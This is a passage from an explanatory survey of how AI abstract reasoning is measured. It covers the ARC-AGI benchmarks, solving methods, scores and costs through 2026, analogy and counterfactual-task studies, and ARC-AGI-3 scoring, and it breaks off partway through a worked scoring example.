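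These numbers are invented, and nobody could calculate real ones exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. The formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests. It implies that a fair test should use new tasks, give few examples, and assume only knowledge that everyone has. Chollet's list of such knowledge, which he took from developmental psychology, covers objects that persist and do not pass through each other, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. It excludes language and learned symbols such as arrows.

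People may mean more by intelligence than efficient learning. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that the everyday idea reduces to efficient learning, but treats it as one sign of intelligence. Chollet also did not claim that his definition was the only correct one.

### An ARC-AGI task by hand

Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), has 1,000 tasks, 200 of them hidden. Each task has a different rule and gives a few demonstrations of it, typically three, that pair an input grid with an output grid. The test-taker has to work out the rule and produce the output grid for a new input. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours, stored as digits. The test-taker has two attempts to get every cell right.

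Here is an invented task, much smaller than a real one, in which 0 is an empty cell. It has two demonstrations:

$$\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\3&0&0\\0&0&5\end{bmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\3&0&5\end{bmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{bmatrix}0&2&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&7\end{bmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&2&7\end{bmatrix}$$

In the first, the 3 moves down one row and the 5 stays where it is. One possible rule is that every coloured cell moves down one row if it can. The second demonstration rules this out, because the 2 moves down two rows. Perhaps every coloured cell goes to the bottom row. That fits both demonstrations, but the test input causes trouble:

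$$\begin{bmatrix}0&6&0\\0&0&8\\0&1&0\end{bmatrix} \rightarrow \; ?$$

The 6 and the 1 are in the same column and cannot both occupy the bottom cell. Someone who thinks of the cells as solid objects will see the demonstrations as things falling, and will stack the 6 on top of the 1:

$$\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&6&0\\0&1&8\end{bmatrix}$$

Neither demonstration showed a stack, so the solver had to choose a description of the rule that also covered the new case. Knowledge about objects made "falling" a more natural choice than "going to the bottom row".

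People are good at these puzzles, though less reliable than some descriptions suggest. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the original hidden tasks and together solved all of them, but they were not chosen to represent the public. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, 1,729 people recruited online for a study averaged 76% on the training tasks and 64% on the harder public evaluation tasks.

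ARC-AGI-2, which followed in March 2025, has the same format but combines more rules in each task. The rules often depend on context, and later steps often depend on the results of earlier ones. In a harder version of the invented task, cells might fall in grids with a red border and rise in grids with a blue border, and then the tallest stack might change colour. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) report in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* that the average test-taker solved 60% of the tasks. Each task was solved by at least two people.

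### Searching for a program

One way to solve such a task is to treat the rule as a short computer program. A developer lists basic operations, such as rotating a grid or sorting a column. A search program runs each operation and combination of operations on the demonstration inputs and keeps the ones that produce the right outputs. In the invented task, "move the zeros in each column to the top" would pass. The difficulty is the number of possible programs, since 100 operations can form a million programs of three steps and a trillion of six.

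Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a system that infers rules from examples without a neural network. It favours programs that describe the demonstrations compactly, and uses built-in pattern detectors to choose which programs to try. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for $0.000035 each.

A language model can propose more likely candidates. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) reviews several systems that use one this way. In 2024 Jeremy Berman had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write candidate programs, score them on the demonstrations and revise the best ones over several generations. The system scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1, at about $29 a task. A year later Berman used Grok 4 and had it revise instructions in plain English instead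 of code, which raised the score to 79.6% and cut the cost to $8.42. Eric Pang's system saved useful pieces of code in a library for later tasks, and scored 77.1% at about $2.56 a task.

### Training on the task itself

Test-time training temporarily adapts a trained model to a single puzzle, using that puzzle's demonstrations. A developer makes many variants of the puzzle by rotating the grids or swapping colours. If every grid in the invented task is turned on its side, the cells fall sideways, but a consistent rule still connects inputs to outputs. The developer adjusts the model's numbers until it does well on these variants, then has it answer several versions of the test input. The developer then undoes the rotation or colour swap in each answer and takes the most common result.

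This method dominated the early contests run by ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains the benchmarks. During the 2024 contest, the record on ARC-AGI-1 under the contest's limits rose from 33% to 55.5% (ARC Prize, 2024). The 2025 winner on ARC-AGI-2, a team called NVARC, combined test-time training with large numbers of artificial puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVARC scored 24.03% at $0.20 a task.

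### Reasoning models and loops

Reasoning models don't need special training on each puzzle, because they can test candidate rules against the demonstrations as they write. The amount of checking varies widely. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 task with 96 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one), while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version set to reason for longer, used 138,000 on the same task.

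Developers can also build the checking into the harness, the software around the model. Moghe and Chin did this with DeepSeek V3.2, after switching off its extended reasoning. When asked for the answer directly, the model solved 15.5% of the 400 public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1. In the harness, five copies of the model separately describe the patterns they find in the demonstrations, and another copy reads all five descriptions and writes a program. The harness runs this program on the demonstrations and shows the model each wrong output beside the right one. The model can then repair its program, or give new copies a summary of what failed and have them look for a different pattern. This raised the score to 67.25%, at $0.62 a task.

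An earlier version without the new searches reached 57.5%. Moghe and Chin found that this version nearly always submitted a correct program if it had written one, so choosing better among its programs would have gained little. It failed because it lacked the right idea. Showing the model its errors so that it could repair the program added less than one percentage point, while letting it abandon the idea and look again added almost ten. In the invented task, a solver who has wrongly decided that the cells move down one row could keep adjusting a program based on that idea and never find the rule.

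Loops also help stronger models, but they add to the cost. A harness from the startup Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and increased the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), Poetiq reported 75% on the public tasks with GPT-5.2, at under $8 per task.

### Very small networks

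The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau developed in 2025, has only 7 million adjustable numbers, while the largest language models have over a trillion. It starts with a guess at the output grid and a block of numbers that serves as scratch paper. It updates the scratch paper several times, uses the result to improve the guess, and repeats this up to 16 times. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

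The repeated improvement may matter less than the name suggests. Moghe and Chin describe a later analysis in which Roye-Azar and colleagues found that the network reached about 94% of its final accuracy after a single step. Combining answers to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle added about ten percentage points. The network solved no puzzles without a label identifying the task. This suggests that much of its success came from training on each task's demonstrations in advance, as in test-time training.

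CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is smaller still, with 76,000 adjustable numbers. For each puzzle, it starts from random values and trains on that puzzle alone to find the shortest description of the grids. This resembles the preference for the simplest justification in Raven's test. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, in about 20 minutes each on one consumer graphics card.

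### Scores and costs from 2024 to 2026

A preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in its most expensive setting, showing that a reasoning model could do well on the test. ARC Prize announced the result as a breakthrough on 20 December 2024. Vahdati and colleagues put the cost at $4,500 a task. The table shows scores and costs from that result onward. ARC Prize tests commercial models on one set of hidden tasks and ranks contest entries on another, so small differences between the two groups mean little.

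| Date | System | Benchmark | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | $4,500 |
| November 2025 | NVARC (contest winner) | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | ARC-AGI-2 | 84.6% | $13.62 |
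| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% | Not listed |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% | Not listed |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen (contest winner) | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | Not listed |

In February 2026, Vahdati and colleagues observed that systems of every type did much worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and took this as a sign of fundamental limits in combining rules. The gap has since almost closed for the strongest models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, less than three points above its score on ARC-AGI-2. The gap is still wide for smaller models. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2 in October 2026.

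Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in November, the same score Claude Fable 5 got in June. The models may all fail on the same item, which could be ambiguous or contain an error. Either way, ARC-AGI-1 can no longer distinguish between the best systems.

The contest has much tighter limits than the tests of commercial models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% on the private tasks and required winners to publish their code. Entries had no internet access during the test, so they could not call a commercial model. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the results of 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, almost four times the previous year's winning score. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) adds that this was the first ARC-AGI Grand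 Prize.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Several copies of an open language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, each write and test programs in a separate workspace, and another agent inspects the solutions and revises the answers. To fit the model's 176 billion parameters onto four modest graphics processors, Frieder removed some parts of the model and stored most of the rest at very low precision. The run took up to twelve hours, an average of at most three minutes for each of the 240 hidden tasks that Case and Danger count in a contest run.

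Frieder attributes the score to many improvements working together, none of them decisive. The main components were familiar by late 2025, including program writing, loops and a strong general model. Much of the rise in scores since then probably came from better models and from engineering that let them run on contest hardware.

### Training on similar puzzles

Critics of the ARC-AGI scores argue that a system may do well because its developers trained it on puzzles like those in the test, which is the same problem DeepMind found with matrices. ARC Prize (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think was given grids of digits with no mention of ARC or colours, yet its reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC uses for those digits. ARC Prize concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. It believed this was helping models on both benchmarks, though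 it did not know how much or whether developers had included the data deliberately.

Chollet strengthens the objection in his 2019 paper, saying that nobody should use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. A language model has vastly more. But most of that knowledge, such as the history of France, gives the model almost no unfair advantage, because Chollet's formula counts only knowledge relevant to the task. Knowledge of a hundred thousand grid puzzles is relevant, and NVARC and the other 2025 winners used artificial puzzles on that scale, according to Vahdati and colleagues.

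One reply is that the test tasks are hidden and each has its own rule, so a model that knows the format and the colours still has to find the rule. This is a fair answer to the charge that models memorise answers, particularly for contest entries, which run offline on private tasks. It is a weaker answer to the charge that models train on similar rules. People wrote the tasks from a limited stock of ideas, such as symmetry, counting and containment, so anyone who generates enough puzzles from the same ideas will produce some that resemble many of the hidden ones. Chollet and colleagues accept that this can happen when public and private tasks are too alike.

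Systems that did not train on ARC puzzles provide better evidence. CompressARC uses only the puzzle it is solving, so its 20% score cannot come from practice on others. Moghe and Chin did not train DeepSeek on ARC. Its general training may have included the public tasks, but the same is true of the version that scored 15.5%, so memory alone does not easily explain why proposing and testing new ideas more than quadrupled the score. These systems show that machines can find some unfamiliar rules from a few examples, but their scores are well below 98.5%, and nobody has measured how much of the difference comes from stronger reasoning rather than practice.

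Another way to check this ability is to change the test's format. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the demonstrations with interactive games. Later models did far better on the games.

### The cost compared with human effort

A second objection is that machines reach these scores at far greater cost than a person would. This was clearly true of o3, at $4,500 a task. In early 2026, Vahdati and colleagues estimated that even the most efficient frontier models still cost 20 to 40 times as much as human effort. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task because ARC Prize considers efficient problem-solving part of intelligence.

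But the cost has fallen quickly. GPT-5.2 Pro matched o3's score a year later for about 1/390 of the price, though Vahdati and colleagues attribute much of the saving to running fewer attempts in parallel. Whether a machine costs less than a person also depends on the person's wage. At $15 an hour, four minutes of work costs a dollar. NVARC and Moghe and Chin's system each cost less than that per task, while Gemini 3 Deep Think cost far more. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues thought that closing the remaining gap in efficiency would take fundamental science and new ideas. Eleven months later, four teams had passed 85% within the contest's limits on computing.

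Cost per task does not include the training that produced the model. Frieder's entry needed only a few minutes for each puzzle because another organisation had already trained Qwen on an enormous amount of text. Chollet's formula includes relevant knowledge and experience but not money, so cheaper chips do not make a system a more efficient learner. A person can solve many of these puzzles without having seen one before.

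Some developers try to reduce the data instead. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on about a thousand ARC puzzles, with the test answers hidden. Training took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card and cost 67 cents. The network solved 44% of the public evaluation tasks, and people recruited online averaged 64% on the same tasks. But those people had years of experience with objects, shapes and counting, while the network had only the puzzles, so the comparison does not show which learns more from the same information.

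## Analogies and altered problems

A system can produce a correct output grid without finding the rule the puzzle's designer had in mind, because it may have used a shortcut or remembered a similar puzzle. Researchers have tried to tell these possibilities apart by changing a problem's surface features, by asking for the rule itself, and by examining what happens inside the model. Much of this work began with analogies, which are meant to be solved by ignoring surface features.

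### How an analogy works

The psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory of analogy (1983) holds that people match things in two situations by the roles they play, and mostly ignore what the things are like. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) reprints two stories from Gentner's research that illustrate this. In the first, Julius the mule sees some pears on a window sill. He suspects they are rotten and wants to find out, but he can't reach them and is disappointed. In the second, Cindy sees some records in a shop. She suspects they are bad and wants to buy them to find out, but she can't afford them and is disappointed.

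The stories match in their relations, though a mule is not much like a girl, nor a pear like a record. In each story, someone doubts something, wants to test the doubt, and meets an obstacle. To make the analogy, a reader gives each thing one partner, pairing Julius with Cindy, the pears with the records, and the height of the sill with the price. Gentner proposed that people prefer a mapping that preserves a connected system of relations, especially causes, over one that preserves scattered resemblances. The mapping also suggests new conclusions. For example, if a farmer lifts Julius up to the sill, the matching event is somebody lending Cindy the money.

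A second story about the same girl and records provides the test. This time Cindy wants the records, can't afford them, gets over her disappointment, and then decides that they are probably boring. Her low opinion now comes after the obstacle instead of before it. A reader who matches causes will choose the first Cindy story as the better analogy, while one who matches only objects has no reason to prefer either.

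### The dispute over altered alphabets

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave these stories and three other kinds of analogy to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that predates reasoning models. To avoid contamination, they invented a version of Raven's matrices made of digits. A simple one looks like this:

$$\begin{bmatrix}2&3&4\\3&4&5\\4&5&?\end{bmatrix}$$

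The answer is 6. Harder problems combined up to three rules. GPT-3 outperformed 40 university students on average. Its odds of a correct answer were 1.9 times theirs when it had to produce the answer and 6.3 times theirs when it chose from a list. However, one student solved every problem.

GPT-3 also beat the average score of 57 students on letter-string problems. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, then i j k l should become i j k m. The kinds of problem that students found hard tended to be hard for GPT-3 too (a correlation of 0.70). Webb and colleagues concluded that the model had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without being trained to do so.

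Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on the order of the alphabet, which appeared many times in its training data. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, found that GPT-3 did poorly on a shuffled alphabet, while people still did well. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, tested this more systematically. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters to new places, or replaced the letters with symbols, and printed the new alphabet above each problem. People averaged 75% over all versions, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. The models' scores fell when the alphabet was changed, while people's scores stayed about the same.

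In their longer study, Lewis and Mitchell also altered the digit matrices by moving the empty cell away from the bottom right corner. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, although it could identify the empty cell when asked. People's went from 72% to 77%. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either. On the story analogies, the order of the answers mattered. In Webb and colleagues' own data, GPT-4 was right 89% of the time when the correct story came first and 61% when it came second.

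People also struggled when a letter-string problem changed the target in a further way, such as reversing it or doubling its letters. They averaged 36%, against 33% for GPT-3.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a scrambled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. In their alphabet, k w b f z t were the 4th to 9th letters, and q a h v g m were the 13th to 18th. In one problem, q a h v becomes q a h m, and the task is to change k w b f in the same way. The last letter moves two places, from v (16th) to m (18th), so f (7th) becomes t (9th) and the answer is k w b t. A model that miscounts will get this wrong even if it has identified the rule.

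They therefore gave GPT-4 the ability to write and run code, which it used to look up the positions of letters. Its accuracy rose to about that of the 196 people given the same kinds of problem, and the result was nearly the same with a second scrambled alphabet. On one type of problem it got nine out of ten wrong, and in those nine it had not used code to measure the gap between letters.

The comparison was flawed, though, because GPT-4 was told to give only the answer when working without code, but was free to reason at length when using it, and usually did. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from writing out the steps. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that GPT-4 could almost always name the next letter in an altered alphabet, which is the only counting their simplest problems required.

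Better models have since made much of this argument out of date. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five newer models 1,200 problems each on a scrambled alphabet. Half the problems involved neighbouring letters, and the rest involved letters two places apart.

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
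| Kimi K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in Webb and colleagues' study averaged 51.5% on the second kind. Long and colleagues do not state whether the models could run code, but GPT-5.4 clearly did not need the familiar alphabet. GLM-5.3's score shows why it is unwise to generalise about language models from one or two of them. Lewis and Mitchell narrowed the scope in the journal version of their longer study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (2025), by changing "Large Language Models" in the title to "GPT Models".

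The early failures were real but not a permanent limit of language models. Nobody has settled whether GPT-3 was reasoning by analogy in 2022 or relying on familiar sequences. That question may stay open, because OpenAI withdrew that version of the model before Lewis and Mitchell finished their experiments.

### Altered mathematics problems and long puzzles

A similar dispute took place over mathematics. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned school word problems into templates, so that a program could change the names and numbers. Models' scores varied between versions and were usually lower than on the original problems. The researchers also added irrelevant remarks. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, yet some models subtracted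 the five small ones. Scores on these problems fell by as much as 65%, though less for o1-preview, the only full-sized reasoning model of the time. The paper had no human comparison, and some people might also wonder why the problem mentioned the small kiwis.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), from much the same group at Apple, caused a bigger argument. It tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules, such as the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved short versions, but beyond a certain length their accuracy fell to zero. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared that length, and giving them the solution method did not help much.

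The shortest solution for $n$ discs takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete the ten-disc puzzle without a mistake in about 36% of attempts ($0.999^{1023}$), and most people would also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves. A collapse can therefore come from a small, constant error rate, even in a system that has learned the rule.

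In a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen pointed out that the longest solutions could not fit within the limit on the models' output. Models did much better when asked for a program that would print the moves. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the Apple study also had no solution, and the researchers counted these as failures by the models.

The reply doesn't explain every failure, because models also failed on the ten-disc puzzle, whose solution fits within the limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 to solve. Familiarity probably helped, because the Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks and that form of the river crossing is much rarer.

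Developers have since replaced all the models in these studies. A current model that can run code can solve the Tower of Hanoi for any number of discs with a few lines of code, and AI systems have now proved new mathematical theorems, which they could not have done by retrieving familiar solutions. The kiwi and Tower of Hanoi results are useful mainly as a record of how models failed in 2024 and early 2025.

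### Whether the rule is the intended one

ConceptARC, which Mitchell and two colleagues published in 2023, is a set of simple puzzles in the ARC format, each built around a single idea such as "inside and outside". In later work, Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute asked models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. Models that received the grids as text often produced the right grid using a rule the puzzle designers hadn't intended.

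The invented task in which coloured cells fall to the bottom of the grid shows how this can happen. In both demonstrations, the cell that falls happens to have the smaller number, so the rule "the cell with the smaller number drops to the bottom row" also fits. A person looking at colours wouldn't infer that rule, because the numbers are only labels for the colours, but a model that receives digits might.

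When the models received pictures instead, they produced far fewer correct grids, but many of the rules they stated were the intended ones. Scores based on grids alone understated the models' grasp of the ideas with pictures and overstated it in the other format. Stated rules are imperfect evidence too, since a model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, avoid relying on explanations by testing whether a model can put the rule to other uses. For each of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, the model gets the usual demonstrations and has to do five things, each in a new conversation. With the falling cells, it would have to:

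- define the rule by writing a program that makes cells fall in any grid
- classify five new pairs of grids as following the rule or not
- generate a new pair that follows it
- edit a faulty pair, for example one in which a cell hangs in mid-air
- invert the rule, by finding a starting grid that would lead to a given result

The researchers also wrote 50 new tasks that no model could have seen. The table shows how often each model produced the correct output grid, as in the ordinary test, and how often it passed all five parts.

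| Model | Public tasks: grid | Public tasks: all five | New tasks: grid | New tasks: all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% | 17% | 2% |

Beger and colleagues present the drop from the first column to the second as a gap between looking competent and being competent, but much of it comes from requiring a pass on all five parts of a task. Gemini passed each part on between 76% and 88% of the public tasks. If its failures on the parts had been unrelated, it would have passed all five on only 40% of tasks, but it did so on 58%. No group of people took the five parts, and a slightly careless person would also score much lower under this rule.

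Another finding is that models "frequently contradict their own formalized rule". When a model had written a correct program but gave a wrong answer in another part, the program disagreed with that answer about 79% of the time on the public tasks. This is almost inevitable, because a correct program disagrees with most wrong answers. The frequency of such errors is more informative. According to the paper's figures, models that had written a correct program misjudged about 7% of the pairs they had to classify, failed to generate a valid pair about 16% of the time, and failed to invert the rule about 10% of the time. They could not see their program while doing this, so some may simply have failed to find the rule again.

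The researchers tried to separate misunderstanding from unreliability by retesting GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had passed everything. It failed at least once 25.5% of the time when given all five parts once each, and 20.2% of the time when given a single part five times. So most of the failures were ones that any repeated test would find, and a small extra share came from using the rule in a different way.

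The results on the new tasks are more troubling. The models did much worse even on the ordinary output grids, perhaps because the new tasks are harder (the researchers place them between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty) and perhaps because the models had trained on the public ones. They also accepted 47% to 71% of the wrong grids people had made, many of which followed a rule close to the right one. However, all the models ran with little reasoning, and stronger ones have come out since.

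### Components that handle abstract symbols

Researchers can also look for a rule among a model's components to find out whether the model represents it. Webb and colleagues' 2024 reply cites early evidence of this kind, including *Function vectors in large language models*, a study in which Eric Todd and colleagues gave models lists of examples, such as words paired with their opposites. They found that a few attention heads, which carry information between words, produced a pattern of numbers that represented the task. When they added this pattern to a model's activations in a different text with no examples, the model often gave the opposite of a word there too.

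*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang and colleagues, including Webb, 2025) traced a rule through several steps. If a model reads "dog lamp dog" and "tree cup tree", followed by "sock moon", the next word should be "sock". If the examples are instead "dog lamp lamp" and "tree cup cup", it should be "moon". The rule is about which word repeats, whatever the words are.

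The study found three groups of attention heads that work in sequence. Heads in the early layers convert words into something like variables, so that "dog" and "tree" both become A, and "lamp" and "cup" both become B. Heads in the middle layers continue the pattern of variables, so after A B A and A B A, they predict that A B will be followed by another A. Heads in the later layers look up which word A stands for this time, which is "sock".

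To check that the heads did this work, the researchers copied activations from a run with one rule into a run with the other. If a group of heads carries the variable, the model should then answer as if the variable had changed, and it did. Disabling the heads also worsened the model's performance.

These results count against the view that language models can only associate particular words with each other. But they cover only open models and very simple rules, and nobody has traced a whole ARC puzzle through a leading model in this way. A model can also have these mechanisms but use them unreliably, which would fit the uneven results on PotARCin.

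### Distant analogies

The two halves of a letter-string problem look alike, as do the demonstrations and the test in an ARC task. For *ARCANA*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) wanted analogies between things that do not look alike, so they wrote 200 grid puzzles based on real objects and events, including gears, candles on a cake, and a cat. In one, teal cells represent ice, blue cells cold water and red cells hot water. Ice melts only if it touches hot water, and then both turn into cold water and the total number of cells stays the same. The puzzle contains no mention of ice or water, so the solver has to recognise them.

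Eighty undergraduates answered 58% of the puzzles correctly, or 69% if answers with small slips in colouring the grid are counted as correct. With slips counted as wrong, GPT-5.2 solved 48%, Gemini 3 Pro 29%, Grok 4.1 Fast 19% and Claude Opus 4.5 7%. The models had several attempts with different prompts and the students had only one, so the real gap is probably larger. However, the researchers left the amount of reasoning at each model's default setting, which may have greatly lowered some models' scores. Claude Opus 4.5 solved more than a third of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so it would very likely solve more than 7% of these puzzles with the same amount of reasoning.

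Recognising the object seemed to help. On puzzles about pulleys, Gemini identified the analogy every time and got 67% of the answers right, while GPT-5.2 never identified it and got none right. Among the students, finding the analogy and finding the answer were moderately correlated (0.39). Some gave the right answer with the wrong analogy, since they could work out what the coloured cells do without thinking of water. ARCANA therefore measures a mixture of distant analogy, ordinary rule-finding and knowledge of the world. Only one of the six students who tried a puzzle based on Kepler's second law of planetary motion solved it.

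Chen and colleagues also built a harness in which models propose possible objects, move on to related ideas, and write and revise programs. It solved 9 of 17 puzzles chosen mostly because models had rarely solved them. Nobody has published scores on ARCANA for the models of late 2026.

### Photographs and video

In all of these tests, someone has already turned the world into letters, digits or coloured cells. Webb and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that this meant GPT-3 did not have to pick out objects and their properties from an image, which is difficult. Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with data and tests, measured this ability with a benchmark of 288 images and 234 video clips from the real world. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the questions, which are about things that the picture implies but doesn't show. One asks whether a car would fit between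 two parked ones, another why someone stops running after a bus, and a third what is on a hidden label when the labels beside it form a number series.

Twenty people averaged 93.1%, while the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting, scored 53.6%. Gemini 4 Argon has since taken first place on the Scale Labs leaderboard with 55.4%, a lead within the margin of error. Progress has still been quick. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model that did so well on ARC-AGI-2 in July, scored only 30.0%.

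The human score partly reflects how the questions were chosen. The researchers kept only the 522 of 3,466 questions whose reviewers all agreed on the answer, so they in effect selected questions that people find clear. That is reasonable for a test of everyday intuition, but it leaves out the many real scenes that people disagree about.

Questions about people's intentions, roles and relationships were the hardest group for 21 of the 25 models. GPT-6 Astra answered 46% of them correctly, compared with 89% for people. Emotional intelligence depends on this kind of perception, which models that do well on written stories about feelings may still lack.

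Guo and colleagues sorted more than 8,500 wrong answers by cause. In 53%, the model had misread something visible, such as the size of a gap or the direction someone was facing. In another 41%, it had missed or misjudged something the scene only implied, including a cue that gave away the answer. Only 5% came from drawing the wrong conclusion after getting the facts right. This suggests that weak abstract reasoning is a small part of what holds models back in real scenes.

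More reasoning helped only sometimes, and raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning setting by one level lowered its score by 14 points on questions about what had happened earlier. Letting a model crop, enlarge and re-examine the picture helped more. With these tools, Claude Opus 5 rose from 31% to 51% on a subset of the questions, and the best combination, which used GPT-6 Astra, reached 59%. The tools cut the number of missed cues by more than a quarter but reduced mistakes about depth only from 102 to 101, since enlarging a flat picture doesn't show how far apart two things are.

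## Exploring an unfamiliar environment without instructions

The puzzles and photographs in those tests come with a question and show all the evidence from the start. But someone using an unfamiliar machine has to try things to find out how it works, and sometimes what it is for. In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 to test this kind of learning. It consists of 135 short video games with no instructions or stated goal.

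### The games

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, they can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. According to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games rely only on the kind of basic knowledge on Chollet's list, such as the idea that objects persist. They contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

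*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes a public game called ft09. Some of its coloured tiles have small patterns that specify which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. A newcomer who knows none of this might click a few tiles to see what changes, notice that the patterned ones seem special, guess that the patterns describe a target, and work out which tiles to click.

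ARC Prize divides the task of handling an unfamiliar environment without instructions into exploring, modelling what happens, setting a goal, and planning. Its earlier benchmarks mainly tested modelling, because they supplied the evidence as demonstrations and their format made the goal obvious.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. ARC Prize published 25 games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 hidden for testing commercial models and another 55 hidden for its contest. The hidden games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones.

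### Scoring

The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people who were also new to the game. Reasoning and running code don't count as actions. For each level the agent completes:

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{\text{human baseline}}{\text{agent's actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 actions. An agent that takes 25 actions scores (20/25)², or 0.64. One that takes 40 scores 0.25, and one that takes 100 scores 0.04. ARC Prize stops the agent at 100 actions, five times the human baseline. An agent that takes 10 actions would score 4, but the cap limits it to 1.15. The formula in the technical report squares the cap too, which would allow 1.32, but the report's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 1.15.

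The score for a game is a weighted average, in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21. If an agent matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes 25 actions instead of 20 on the fourth, and gets no further, its score is:

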